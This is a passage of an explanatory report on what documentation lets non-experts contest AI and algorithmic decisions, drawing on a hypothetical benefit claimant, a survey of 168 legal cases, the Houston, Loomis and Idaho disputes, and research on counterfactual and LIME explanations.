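# What documentation lets a non-expert contest an AI model

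## What does it take for a non-expert to contest a model?

AI documentation is the written material that accompanies an AI system. It covers what the system is for, what data its developers used, how it performed in tests, where it tends to fail and, in some cases, what part it played in a decision about a particular person. Companies publish some of it voluntarily, and laws require the rest. Both practices are based partly on the idea that people who can read about a system are better able to object to it.

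Most people affected by AI systems have no training in machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. The fitted software is called a model, and an AI system is a product that contains one or more models. To contest, or challenge, a model is to argue that a decision, a system or its release is wrong and to seek a change. Grumbling and quietly working around the system do not count. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 real disputes and included only those in which identifiable people took concrete steps and made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority.

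### Who objects, and to what

A non-expert overseer is anyone without machine-learning training who has a stake in a system or a duty to check it. The most obvious is the affected person, the subject of a decision the system helps to make. The term also covers the caseworker who sees a score and must decide how to act on it, the elected member who votes on whether to keep paying for the software, the judge who hears an appeal, and the journalists and campaigners who look for patterns across many people's cases. Their powers differ greatly. A judge can order a company to hand over a file, while a claimant usually receives only a letter.

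Different kinds of challengers tend to play different roles. Pi and colleagues found that individuals mostly use complaints and lawsuits to respond to harm they have already suffered. Public-interest groups take up harms too diffuse for one person to trace to whoever is responsible. Unions, professional bodies and employees sometimes object before any harm has occurred, as Google staff did over Project Nimbus, the company's contract with the Israeli government. Regulators can also become challengers when gaps in the law or national borders limit their power. For example, several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, which has largely avoided paying.

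Non-experts may contest a single decision, such as a refused loan, a stopped benefit or a wrongful arrest. They may also object more broadly to how a deployer (the body that uses a system) runs the system, or to its being used at all. The Dutch childcare-benefits algorithm, which treated foreign and dual nationality as risk factors, drew these broader challenges, as did the grading algorithm that British students forced out of use in 2020.

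People may also contest a provider's decision to release a model. A provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Such a decision is harder to contest because there may be no victim yet. The nearest example among the 43 disputes is the Pause Letter, the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to temporarily stop training their most powerful models. It failed despite plenty of signatures and publicity. Pi and colleagues attribute such failures to harms that had not yet happened and demands that conflicted with an institution's core interests.

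Disputes often start with one person's bad outcome and widen to the design of the system or the habits of the organisation behind it. But the 14 experts in AI regulation and design whom Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* thought that individual challenges mainly serve the individual and have less potential to change a system than collective ones. A document that helps somebody win back a benefit may therefore be of little use to a councillor who wants the software switched off.

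### An invented claimant

Linda Marsh is a hypothetical school kitchen worker in an English town who claims housing benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes pay their rent. Her council uses a system that scores every claim for possible fraud. Her employer pays her every four weeks, so once a year two paydays fall in the same calendar month. For that month, the system records twice the income she declared and flags her claim. A caseworker sees the flag, doubts her figures and ends the benefit. In its letter to her, the council gives one reason, that it could not confirm her income, and does not mention the score.

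Real claimants face something close to this. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a risk model to rank housing-benefit cases nationally. Runnymede Borough Council tells residents that from October 2020 it would receive its share of the 400,000 top-ranked cases for full review. There are about two million claimants, according to The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit*. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) is based on data the campaign group obtained from the department. The national model is used to find unreported changes of circumstances, including honest mistakes, whereas Linda Marsh's council uses its own system to look for fraud.

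### The steps of a challenge

To contest a decision, Linda Marsh first has to know that it was made and that a system had a part in it. She then needs a ground for objecting, evidence to support it, a forum (a person or body with power to hear the objection and order a change), a standard by which the forum will judge her case, and a remedy if she wins. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which a failure at any stage blocks every later stage, and names five ways it can fail.

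| Step | What Linda Marsh needs | Failure, in Stewart's terms | Stewart's proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing of the decision | To learn that a score played a part | No separate type | None listed |
| A ground | A reason to think the decision wrong | Opacity | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | The income figures behind the score | Explanation without evidence | A right to check, compare and test |
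| A forum | Somebody who can restore the benefit | Evidence without forum | A mandatory route of appeal |
| A standard | A rule on what counts as proof of income | Forum without standards | Published standards and precedents |
| A remedy | Her money, and a corrected record | Standards without remedies | A duty to put errors right |

The gap in the top row matters. Stewart uses "opacity" to describe the position of someone who receives a decision without knowing why, such as an applicant whom a company rejects without giving a reason. Linda Marsh has a reason, but no hint that there is a score to ask about. She might send in her payslips and win without anybody looking at the system, or she might spend months arguing about the wrong thing.

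Stewart's main complaint is about access to evidence. In his example, a loan applicant learns that her credit history is too short, but she cannot check whether the lender read her file correctly, compare her treatment with that of similar applicants, or see whether a corrected entry would change the result. Evidence access means being able to do at least one of these things. Linda Marsh might get it from a printout of the monthly incomes the system used, the scores of other tenants paid every four weeks, or a rerun of her claim with her wages spread evenly over the year. Stewart relies here on a survey of 168 legal cases, though he warns that disputes that reach a court or regulator are a skewed sample.

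How much evidence she needs depends on what she asks for. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that suffices to trigger a review from evidence that suffices to overturn a decision. A calendar with her paydays marked on it would probably be enough for a review. They also point out that developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable in general, but the person affected has to find the error in her own case.

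The caseworker makes the model harder to contest, because the council can reply that a person, not the software, ended the benefit. Pi and colleagues report that the American health insurer UnitedHealth has defended its own algorithm as merely advisory. Stewart answers that either the score influenced the official, in which case its errors need explaining, or it did not, in which case it is hard to see why the organisation uses it. This is a good argument, but it only helps a claimant who knows about the score and can put the question to somebody who must reply.

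That somebody does not have to be a judge. The experts who spoke to Schmude and colleagues distinguished the courts from channels such as mediation and ombudspersons, and one remarked that most legal life happens outside the courtroom. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets three conditions for a real challenge in any venue: people know that they can object and how, someone impartial reviews the decision, and the remedy fixes the problem. Restoring Linda Marsh's benefit would not meet the third condition if the flag stayed on her file and could stop her payments again next year.

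Real disputes don't follow a fixed sequence of steps. When officials block one route, challengers often recast the complaint and try another, and some disputes end quickly. The British grading dispute was over within the year because the harm was immediate, everyone could see which decision had caused it, the authorities had an easy alternative, and the press was watching. Documentation matters most for someone like a lone tenant with a disputed payslip, who has no such public support.

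### Explanation, recourse and contestation

Contestation is different from explanation and recourse. An explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, and recourse is advice on what to change about oneself to get a better outcome next time. Researchers have often promoted explanations as a means to contestation.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses a refused loan to distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the bank's judgment that she would not have repaid, and wants to know what would make her a better risk, such as clearing her other debts. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid without any such change and that the bank misjudged her.

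For Linda Marsh, an explanation might be that her recorded income doubled in October. Recourse might be advice to ask her employer to pay her monthly. That could work for her, but it would leave the council's mistake in place for every other tenant on four-weekly pay. To contest the decision, she has to show that her income never doubled.

Recourse also assumes a cooperative institution, as Huang and Grote observe, while contestation is adversarial. An organisation that fears a lawsuit or damage to its reputation has some reason to hide its errors. Recourse and contestation also tend to require different facts, so one explanation will rarely serve both. Good advice concerns things a person can change, such as getting another internship before reapplying for a job, whereas a discrimination complaint usually concerns fixed traits such as age or race.

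Explanations can still help someone who wants to object. If the letter had mentioned the doubled income, Linda Marsh would have quickly spotted the mistake. She would then have had grounds to object and could have looked for evidence.

### The documents

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It is a structured record, one or two pages long, of one model's intended uses, data, limits and test results, with the results broken down by group, such as age or skin type. They listed affected people among its readers and thought it might help these people pursue remedies. Huang and Grote instead see the card as a way to communicate to the public that a model is reliable overall, which does not show that it was right about a particular person.

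A system card is a developer's report on a whole AI product or on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes sections on the model's capabilities, tests of its safeguards, user wellbeing and honesty. Such cards mostly concern how models are released. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company released one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

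The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires the provider of a high-risk system to produce technical documentation. Its readers are national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether products comply with EU rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, beginning with the system's purpose, its version and its connections to other software and hardware. The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

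In a notice, a deployer tells an affected person that it has made a decision, why it made it, and how to object. The AI Act comes close to this. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to obtain an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. Linda Marsh could not use this right because the Act does not bind an English council.

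A public register is a list of systems that anyone can look up. In the EU, providers must enter high-risk systems in the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, and public administrations must enter their use of them. The public can see everything except some security-related entries. Britain has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) describes a phased mandatory rollout across government. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages but does not require bodies outside central government, such as councils, to use the standard, so Linda Marsh may search the register and find nothing.

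An impact assessment is a forecast, made before a system is used, of whom it may harm and what the deployer will do about it. The version described on the European Commission's *Article 27* page applies mainly to public bodies and private firms that provide public services. It must cover the groups at risk, human oversight and arrangements for complaints. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale.

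Only the notice is both about Linda Marsh and addressed to her.

### Support for challenge, and reassurance

A document can also discourage readers who ought to object. In this report, a document supports challenge if it makes readers object more often to faulty systems than to sound ones, and it reassures if it lowers objections whether or not the system is faulty. The distinction is this report's own standard for judging documents, and the works named above do not use it.

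As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 people consider a faulty benefits system and another 100 a sound one, and that 30 in each group would object if they had nothing to read. If a document raises the number of objectors to 55 for the faulty system and lowers it to 15 for the sound one, it helps people challenge the faulty system. If both numbers fall to 10, the document has reassured both groups. If both rise to 60, it has only made people suspicious, and officials will spend time on unfounded complaints. One expert interviewed by Schmude and colleagues worried about such complaints, from people who appeal merely to delay a decision that is inconvenient to them but otherwise acceptable.

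The opposite danger is that an organisation gains trust it does not deserve. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's point that organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. A clear, courteous document can have the same effect even if no one intends it. Linda Marsh's letter is short and polite and gives a reason, so she may well read it, look at her payslips and decide that the mistake must have been hers.

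## What did people who won a challenge have in their hands?

Court records show what people had when they won or lost, so they are a good guide to what a claimant like Linda Marsh would need. Stewart, whose list of five ways a challenge can fail appears above, gathered 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded how much the challengers in each case could find out about the system. Challengers nearly always won if they could see some evidence and nearly always lost if they could see none. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, though, and individual cases are a better guide to which documents made the difference.

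### Stewart's survey of 168 cases

Stewart reviewed about 800 results from two legal databases, then added enforcement actions by American regulators and cases from academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups. He kept a case if an algorithm had played a material part in a decision that harmed identifiable people or groups, someone had formally contested the decision, and the records showed an outcome or enough of the proceedings to classify the case. The cases include EU rulings on credit scores and disputes over hiring software, tenant screening, facial recognition and welfare fraud.

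He then sorted the cases by how much evidence the challengers could get. Challengers had full access if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue that different inputs would have changed the result. They had partial access if they saw the outputs, or could infer a pattern from aggregate figures, but did not see the inputs or the logic. They had no access if the system stayed opaque throughout. He counted a challenge as successful if it produced a judgment for the challengers, a court order, a regulator's formal finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

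Of the 168 cases, 120 had ended. Challengers with full or partial access won 101 of 109, and challengers without access won 1 of 11. The one win without access came from California, where fraud checks had locked many people out of state benefits. Public anger and pressure from legislators got that decision reversed in 2021, and evidence about the system played no part.

Successful challengers used evidence in ways that the loan applicant in Stewart's example could not. Stewart calls these verification (of the inputs and how the system processed them), comparison (with similar people or the overall pattern of results) and testing (with altered inputs). He would like to make testing a legal right.

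In its case against iTutorGroup, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the American agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, compared results across many applicants and showed that the company's hiring software was filtering out people over 55. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023. A rejected applicant could not have seen this pattern in her own rejection letter, however well the company had written it.

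Stewart also checked whether detailed explanations helped. He counted an explanation as detailed if the organisation disclosed specific factors and their weights, thresholds or contributions to the result.

| Explanation given | Challenges won with evidence access | Challenges won without evidence access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

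The quality of the explanation made no visible difference in either column. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost. Stewart concludes that what an organisation tells people matters far less than whether they can check it.

That conclusion goes further than the table supports. Nearly everyone with evidence won anyway, so an explanation could add little to their chances, and only 13 cases lacked evidence. The table also omits people who never brought a case, some of whom might have objected if they had been given a better explanation. The figures do suggest that a good explanation can't replace evidence once a dispute reaches a court or regulator.

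Evidence was not always enough either, and no document will help a challenger whose complaint the law does not recognise. Challengers lost all six cases against online platforms, although Stewart classes all six as having full access. He attributes the losses to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He admits that six cases are too few to prove much, and for one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, his appendix lists an anti-terrorism statute as well as Section 230.

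### Problems with the survey

Stewart acknowledges the most serious problem, which is selection. Lawyers turn away clients whose cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the records. Some challengers obtain evidence, find nothing wrong and drop their challenge. Companies often settle when disclosure would embarrass them, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Any of these could produce a high success rate among people with evidence, even if the evidence did little to help them. Stewart therefore claims only to show where challenges fail, not that giving people access would make them win.

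His rule for borderline cases adds to the difficulty. He recorded partial access if challengers could state a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalises applicants over 50, and no access if they could only say that the system was biased. But people with a strong case can usually say what went wrong even without a document. "Partial access" may therefore partly measure how strong the case already was, which makes it less surprising that 56 of the 58 finished cases in that group succeeded. The pattern doesn't depend entirely on this rule, because challengers with full access won 45 of 51 cases, and all six losses were the platform cases.

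Stewart also did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same answer about access in 47 of them. That consistency does not show that anyone else would agree with him.

The group without access is so small that the classification of a few cases matters. Stewart's main table has 11 finished cases in this group, his table on explanations has 13, and his appendix has 14. In the text he describes disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but in the appendix he lists all three as having no access. Moving those three cases from one group to the other would explain the gap between 11 and 14. The success rate for the group without access stays below 10 per cent whichever total is right.

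The reasons for these losses are a bigger concern. Of the 13 losses in the appendix, three were disputes with Uber and Lyft that arbitration clauses kept out of court, and better documents would not have changed that. Two more were complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer-protection agency, which took no action.

The winners are also a mixed group. Stewart counts as successes Amazon's decision to scrap its hiring tool after an internal audit and the Federal Trade Commission's action against the delivery company Grubhub over hidden fees. Neither involved a non-expert contesting a decision about herself. The survey is reasonable evidence that people rarely win in court while a system stays closed to them, but it can't show how much any particular document would have helped.

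### Houston teachers' scores

From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with its own software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS compared the growth in test results among a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. For example, a teacher with a score of −3 and a standard error of 1.2 would get an index of −2.5. Any index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories.

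The district gave teachers an overview of the approach, a general description of the method and a guide to understanding their own reports. It also gave each teacher a list of the pupils linked to her and the share of their teaching she was responsible for. A good model card and a good notice would together provide roughly the same information.

The teachers had nothing that let them check their scores. Education Week (2017) reported that even the district could not see how SAS calculated them. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district did not audit the results. The district also refused repeated public-records requests for the information. The teachers' union hired an expert who saw far more of the computer code than any teacher could, but he still could not reproduce the scores.

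One of the most damaging documents was a list of frequently asked questions. In it, the district explained that it would not recalculate a single teacher's score after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher and the new run might change everyone else's results. A reader needed no training in statistics to understand that answer. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not confirm her own score without the data behind all the others.

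The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had even been able to question its director. In Stewart's terms, they had an explanation but no means of verification, and an appeals court held that the explanation was no substitute for the samples.

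The teachers succeeded only on this argument. They also argued that the scores were biased against some kinds of teacher, varied too much from year to year and were a poor measure of good teaching. Judge Smith dismissed that claim because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools if they have some rational basis. He also did not order SAS to reveal its software. If a public body makes such important decisions with a secret algorithm that nobody can check, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

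His ruling allowed the claim to go to trial but did not decide it, and the two sides then settled. According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel of teachers and officials to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Houston is not on Stewart's list, and it doesn't fit his categories well. The teachers had their scores, which might count as partial access. But they won because they could prove that the scores were impossible to check. The proof came mostly from the district's admissions, some in documents it had written for teachers and others in sworn answers it gave only because the union had sued.

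### State v. Loomis

A year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a different result in *State v. Loomis*. It upheld the use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, in sentencing a defendant who had objected to it. According to Stewart, Loomis could not verify his score, compare his treatment with that of similar defendants or find out how the tool weighed its inputs.

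Judge Smith noted in a footnote that the score in *Loomis* was not the determining factor in the sentence. Houston's lawyers made much the same argument about the teachers' scores, saying that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer was free to ignore it.

The district's own policies undermined this argument. In 2012 it made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and the school board monitored progress. Principals' evaluations depended partly on meeting that goal. Judge Smith did not believe that a hearing officer would freely disregard a score the district considered so important.

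One case concerned a criminal sentence and the other a public job, so the paperwork can't explain the whole difference between them. But the paperwork is a useful lead for someone like Linda Marsh, whose council can say that a caseworker made the decision. If the council had a target for how many flagged claims caseworkers should stop, that target might help her more than a technical description of the model.

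### Disability budgets in Idaho

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows what challengers can find when they do gain access to a system's workings. Idaho pays for home and community care for adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 3,600 people were in the scheme, and participants sued after the state cut some of their budgets in 2011. The main ruling is the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016).

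An assessor visited the participant, filled in a six-page inventory of needs by hand and typed the answers into a form. To set the budget, the software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one participant in 2011–12, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other answers in the same way.

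Participants could see this arithmetic, because the state attached the inventory and the calculation to each budget notice. But the court found the notice inadequate because it didn't explain why people's budgets were lower than the year before, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The calculation listed all of the current year's additions and subtractions, which was of limited use to someone trying to find out what had changed.

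The state at first refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represented the participants. Once the state had to reveal the formula, the participants' lawyers could investigate how officials had built the tool. The state had started with records for 3,512 participants but threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had missing information or identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The state finally built the tool from 733 records, about a fifth of the original number.

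Officials themselves estimated that the tool produced inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 per cent of participants, which was just as damaging. Staff had reconsidered the tool's figures until the state abolished that procedure, and 62 per cent of budgets had gone up after reconsideration. The state had never checked how many people received too little.

It replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Judge Lynn Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people could still have inadequate budgets. Good group results in a model card likewise don't rule out errors in individual cases, although a bad average can help a challenger show that errors are common.

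Criticizing the general quality of their scores did not help Houston's teachers, but the participants in Idaho won partly because the tool was unreliable. One likely reason for the difference is that Idaho's own figures showed the tool failing many people, whereas the experts in Houston were still debating what the scores measured. Nobody needs to understand machine learning to see the problem with having only 733 usable records out of 3,512. But those numbers were not in the participants' notices. They came from internal records and from officials whom the lawyers had questioned under oath.

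For an individual appeal, the most important document was a 20-page booklet in which the assessor scored a person's abilities and behaviour. The assessor copied the points by hand onto worksheets and added them up. A copying or addition error of a few points could change the person's budget by thousands of dollars.

Participants could look at particular questions and answers in their booklets but could not copy them. Hearing officers also refused to make the state provide the booklet for appeals. Its publisher worried that it would lose sales and that people would learn how to answer. The court said that people cannot prove errors in a booklet that the state can keep out of the hearing. It ordered the state to let participants see the parts they needed and show those parts to whoever was deciding the appeal.

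### The people who read the documents

Most participants needed help even to read the notice. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who helped people with appeals, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho that most of her clients could not read it and none could handle an appeal alone. She described spending hours collecting documents, persuading witnesses to testify and working out which papers mattered. Many relatives and carers struggled too. Lawyers asked an official how the state made sure that people without a family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal. She said she was not aware of the state doing anything.

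Judge Winmill ordered the state to find every participant a suitable helper before confirming a cut. He also told it to define "health and safety", a standard that many appeals depended on but no one had written down. Stewart's sequence of steps covers a missing standard but not a missing helper, although he concedes that many people may need professionals to use the evidence they obtain.

His data are consistent with this. Government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of their finished cases, while challengers who relied on private lawyers or represented themselves had no access at all in 9 of their 32. A well-funded challenger can more easily obtain documents and pay someone to interpret them.

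The Idaho participants' lawyers needed years to do this. The court awarded them $400,234 in fees for about four years of work. The state tried to avoid paying for their investigation of the budget tool, but the court refused because it found that understanding the tool had been crucial to the winning arguments. Each side also had an expert, and the two disagreed about how to fix the tool.

A claimant with a disputed housing-benefit payment can't spend that much. But 16 named participants brought the Idaho case on behalf of everyone in the scheme, so one group of lawyers and experts could do the reading for thousands of people. One of the court's orders also requires the state to give participants copies of their budget calculations and show them how it arrived at its formulas, according to the ACLU of Idaho's summary in *Important Documents*. Support brokers and service coordinators can request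 assessment papers for participants, and Medicaid will train and pay them to help with appeals, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

### Idaho since the 2016 ruling

The state also agreed to replace the budget tool and chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. An assessor discusses 49 items with the participant and rates each from 0 to 4 on what type of support the participant needs, how often they need it and how much time it takes in a day.

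This time the state proposed a much fuller notice, including a "Family Friendly Report" that listed every item, the participant's rating and the scoring key. The state argued that people who had all this did not need the assessors' manual. The publisher refused to let participants have the manual under any circumstances, even though it was selling copies on its own website.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) denied the state's request to withhold the manual. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale gave the example of an item called "interacting with community members". Only the manual listed what assessors should consider when rating it. A participant might therefore know her rating and understand the key, yet be unable to show that the assessor had applied the scale wrongly. The judge did not decide whether the notice itself was adequate or require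 the state to send everyone a manual. She suggested giving all or part of it to people appealing a cut, or having independent assessors who had the manual help participants and testify for them.

According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 states and the District of Columbia were using the disputed assessment. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to look for another tool. When the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho issued its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the state was almost three years past a June 2022 deadline, and the court held it in contempt.

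Judge Winmill faulted the state for deciding by itself to postpone the new system when it could have asked the court for more time. According to a January 2026 account in legislative records (Idaho Legislature, 2026), the state had been on course to introduce the new model in June 2022, but the participants' lawyers raised new concerns that spring. The judge did not blame the state for choosing an assessment with a secret manual. A working group that included the participants' own lawyers had evaluated it alongside two others, and apparently nobody had foreseen the problem.

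The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) shows that in September 2025 the state was still explaining to the public how it would select a replacement. The old tool remains in use, but the settlement lets participants return to the budgets they had before it if those were higher.

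## Do explanations help people catch a wrong decision?

The Idaho participants received the full arithmetic behind their budgets, but it did little to help them find mistakes. For many newer systems, printing the arithmetic wouldn't be useful to anyone, so researchers have built tools that produce a short explanation of a single decision after a model has made it. These explanations reveal less about a person's case than they seem to, and in several experiments they made people worse at noticing errors. They work best when readers can quickly check them against something they already know.

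### Three ways to explain a refused loan

Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrated three common kinds of explanation on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, 700 of them good credit risks and 300 bad. They trained simple models on most of the data and looked for refusals whose explanations clashed with common sense.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's details that would have changed the decision. The model refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but it would have accepted the same person's request for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get.

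LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula shows which details pushed the model's estimate up or down. For this applicant, the loan amount had a positive weight of 0.0614. Like the counterfactual, this weight indicated that asking for more money helped.

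The Anchors method looks for a rule that settles the decision for nearly all similar applicants, whatever their other details. For a different applicant, the rule combined a long repayment period with certain codes for the state of the person's current account. The model refused all 83 applicants in its training data who fitted the rule, but this applicant was a good risk.

Neither of the first two explanations proves that the model was wrong to refuse that particular applicant, though all these explanations look like signs of a bad model. The model behind the first two was bad because it classified 68 per cent of applicants correctly, slightly fewer than a lender would by approving everybody.

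### What counts as a wrong decision

To show why, Freiesleben and colleagues define exactly what it means for a decision to be wrong. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. The answer, *y*, is 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. Nobody can observe *y* when she applies, so the lender relies on details such as her income, together called *x*. The true proportion of people with those details who will repay is *p(x)*. The lender picks a threshold, τ, and lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above it.

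In practice the lender doesn't know *p(x)* either. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and a file of recorded details, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. This gives three decisions that can differ.

| Decision | The lender approves if | It depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 | Whether she really will repay |
| Epistemically correct | *p(x)* > τ | Her true details and the true chance for people like her |
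| Actual | *p̂(x̃)* > τ | The details on file and the model's estimate |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the one in the top row, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the one in the middle row. Suppose a lender requires at least an 80 per cent chance of repayment. An applicant's true chance is 90 per cent, but a typing error in her file lowers the model's estimate to 60 per cent, so the lender refuses her. Her refusal is epistemically contestable. Now suppose her file is accurate and the model correctly estimates her chance at 70 per cent. The lender refuses her, although she would have repaid. This refusal is normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable, because her true chance is below the threshold. A lender that sets this threshold accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid.

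These definitions hold decision makers to their own standards. They can't settle whether 80 per cent is a fair threshold, or whether a council should be scoring its tenants at all. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this narrow approach because a lender negotiating with an applicant will find it awkward to reject its own principles.

### Why an explanation finds only a nearby error

A slightly adapted version of one of their counterexamples shows the problem. A lender knows one number about each applicant, a score between 0 and 1 that equals the person's true chance of repaying. The threshold for a loan is an estimated 50 per cent chance of repaying, but the lender's model wrongly doubles every score below 0.5. An applicant with a score of 0.20 is estimated at 40 per cent and refused, while an almost identical applicant with a score of 0.26 is estimated at 52 per cent and gets a loan.

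A counterfactual explanation would reveal this to the first applicant, who could reasonably complain that the lender treats similar people differently. She would be right that the model had made a mistake, but the lender was correct to refuse her. The mistake was approving the other person's loan, since a 26 per cent chance of repayment is far below the threshold.

A clash of this kind shows that at least one of two similar decisions is wrong, but not which one. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "somewhere contestability". A strange result from LIME supports an even weaker conclusion, that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere nearby, and that error may not affect anyone's decision. In the same example, the model's estimates fall as scores rise above 0.5, which is absurd, but an applicant with a score of 0.60 still gets an estimate of 80 per cent and is correctly given a loan.

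Common sense can also be mistaken. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Nearly every model makes some errors, so a lender can also admit that its model has a flaw and still defend the decision.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: wrong information in the file, important facts that the model didn't use, and equally good models that make conflicting predictions about the person.

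Wrong information is the most straightforward ground for contesting a decision. The applicant has to show that the lender recorded her details incorrectly and that the correct details would have led to a different result. To do this, she needs to see her file and have what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which lets her run the model on altered inputs. The lender can hardly object, because her argument assumes that its model works. Linda Marsh's complaint is of this type. She would have a very strong case if rerunning the model with the correct details removed the flag, and if the flag remained, she would know to look for another cause.

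Some facts matter even though the system has no place to record them. A student whom a detector accuses of cheating might produce early drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. A professor would take these into account, and Freiesleben and colleagues think users of algorithms should do the same. They consider presenting such facts the closest that most people can get to showing that a decision was normatively wrong. It is hard, though. In a loan case, for example, the lender has no model that includes the new fact and can't rerun the case with it, so the applicant has to persuade somebody that the fact should change the result.

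They also offer a proof that, with the best possible predictions, considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, the proof works for a threshold of 50 per cent but can fail for a stricter one. Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 90 per cent, and 285 out of 300 similar applicants would repay. It lends to all 300 and makes 15 mistakes. A new fact then separates 200 people who are certain to repay from 100 people of whom 85 would. The lender now refuses those 100 and makes 85 mistakes, all of them refusals of people who would have repaid. It may still prefer this because it avoids 15 bad loans. Collecting more facts about everybody therefore won't necessarily reduce wrongful refusals, but an individual with a strong new fact should still get a hearing.

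The third kind of evidence comes from the arbitrary choices developers make when they build a model, such as the random numbers that start the training process. Different choices can produce many models that are equally accurate overall but give different decisions for the same person. Suppose the lender builds ten such models, and six reject an applicant while four accept her. Six are wrong if she should get the loan, and four are wrong if she should not. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

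That is a good reason to look at her case again, but it's weaker than the other two kinds of evidence. The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it can't exceed 50 per cent and can't by itself show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Ten models that agree may also share the same mistake. Usually only the lender has the data to build the extra models, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to choose them at random, without looking at the applicant's details.

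### Discrimination and the right to ask questions

Huang and Grote find more use for counterfactuals, in part because Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. Suppose a hiring model rejects a woman but would have given her an interview if she had been white and everything else had stayed the same. That fact about her own case gives her a ground for complaint even if race wasn't the main reason for her rejection.

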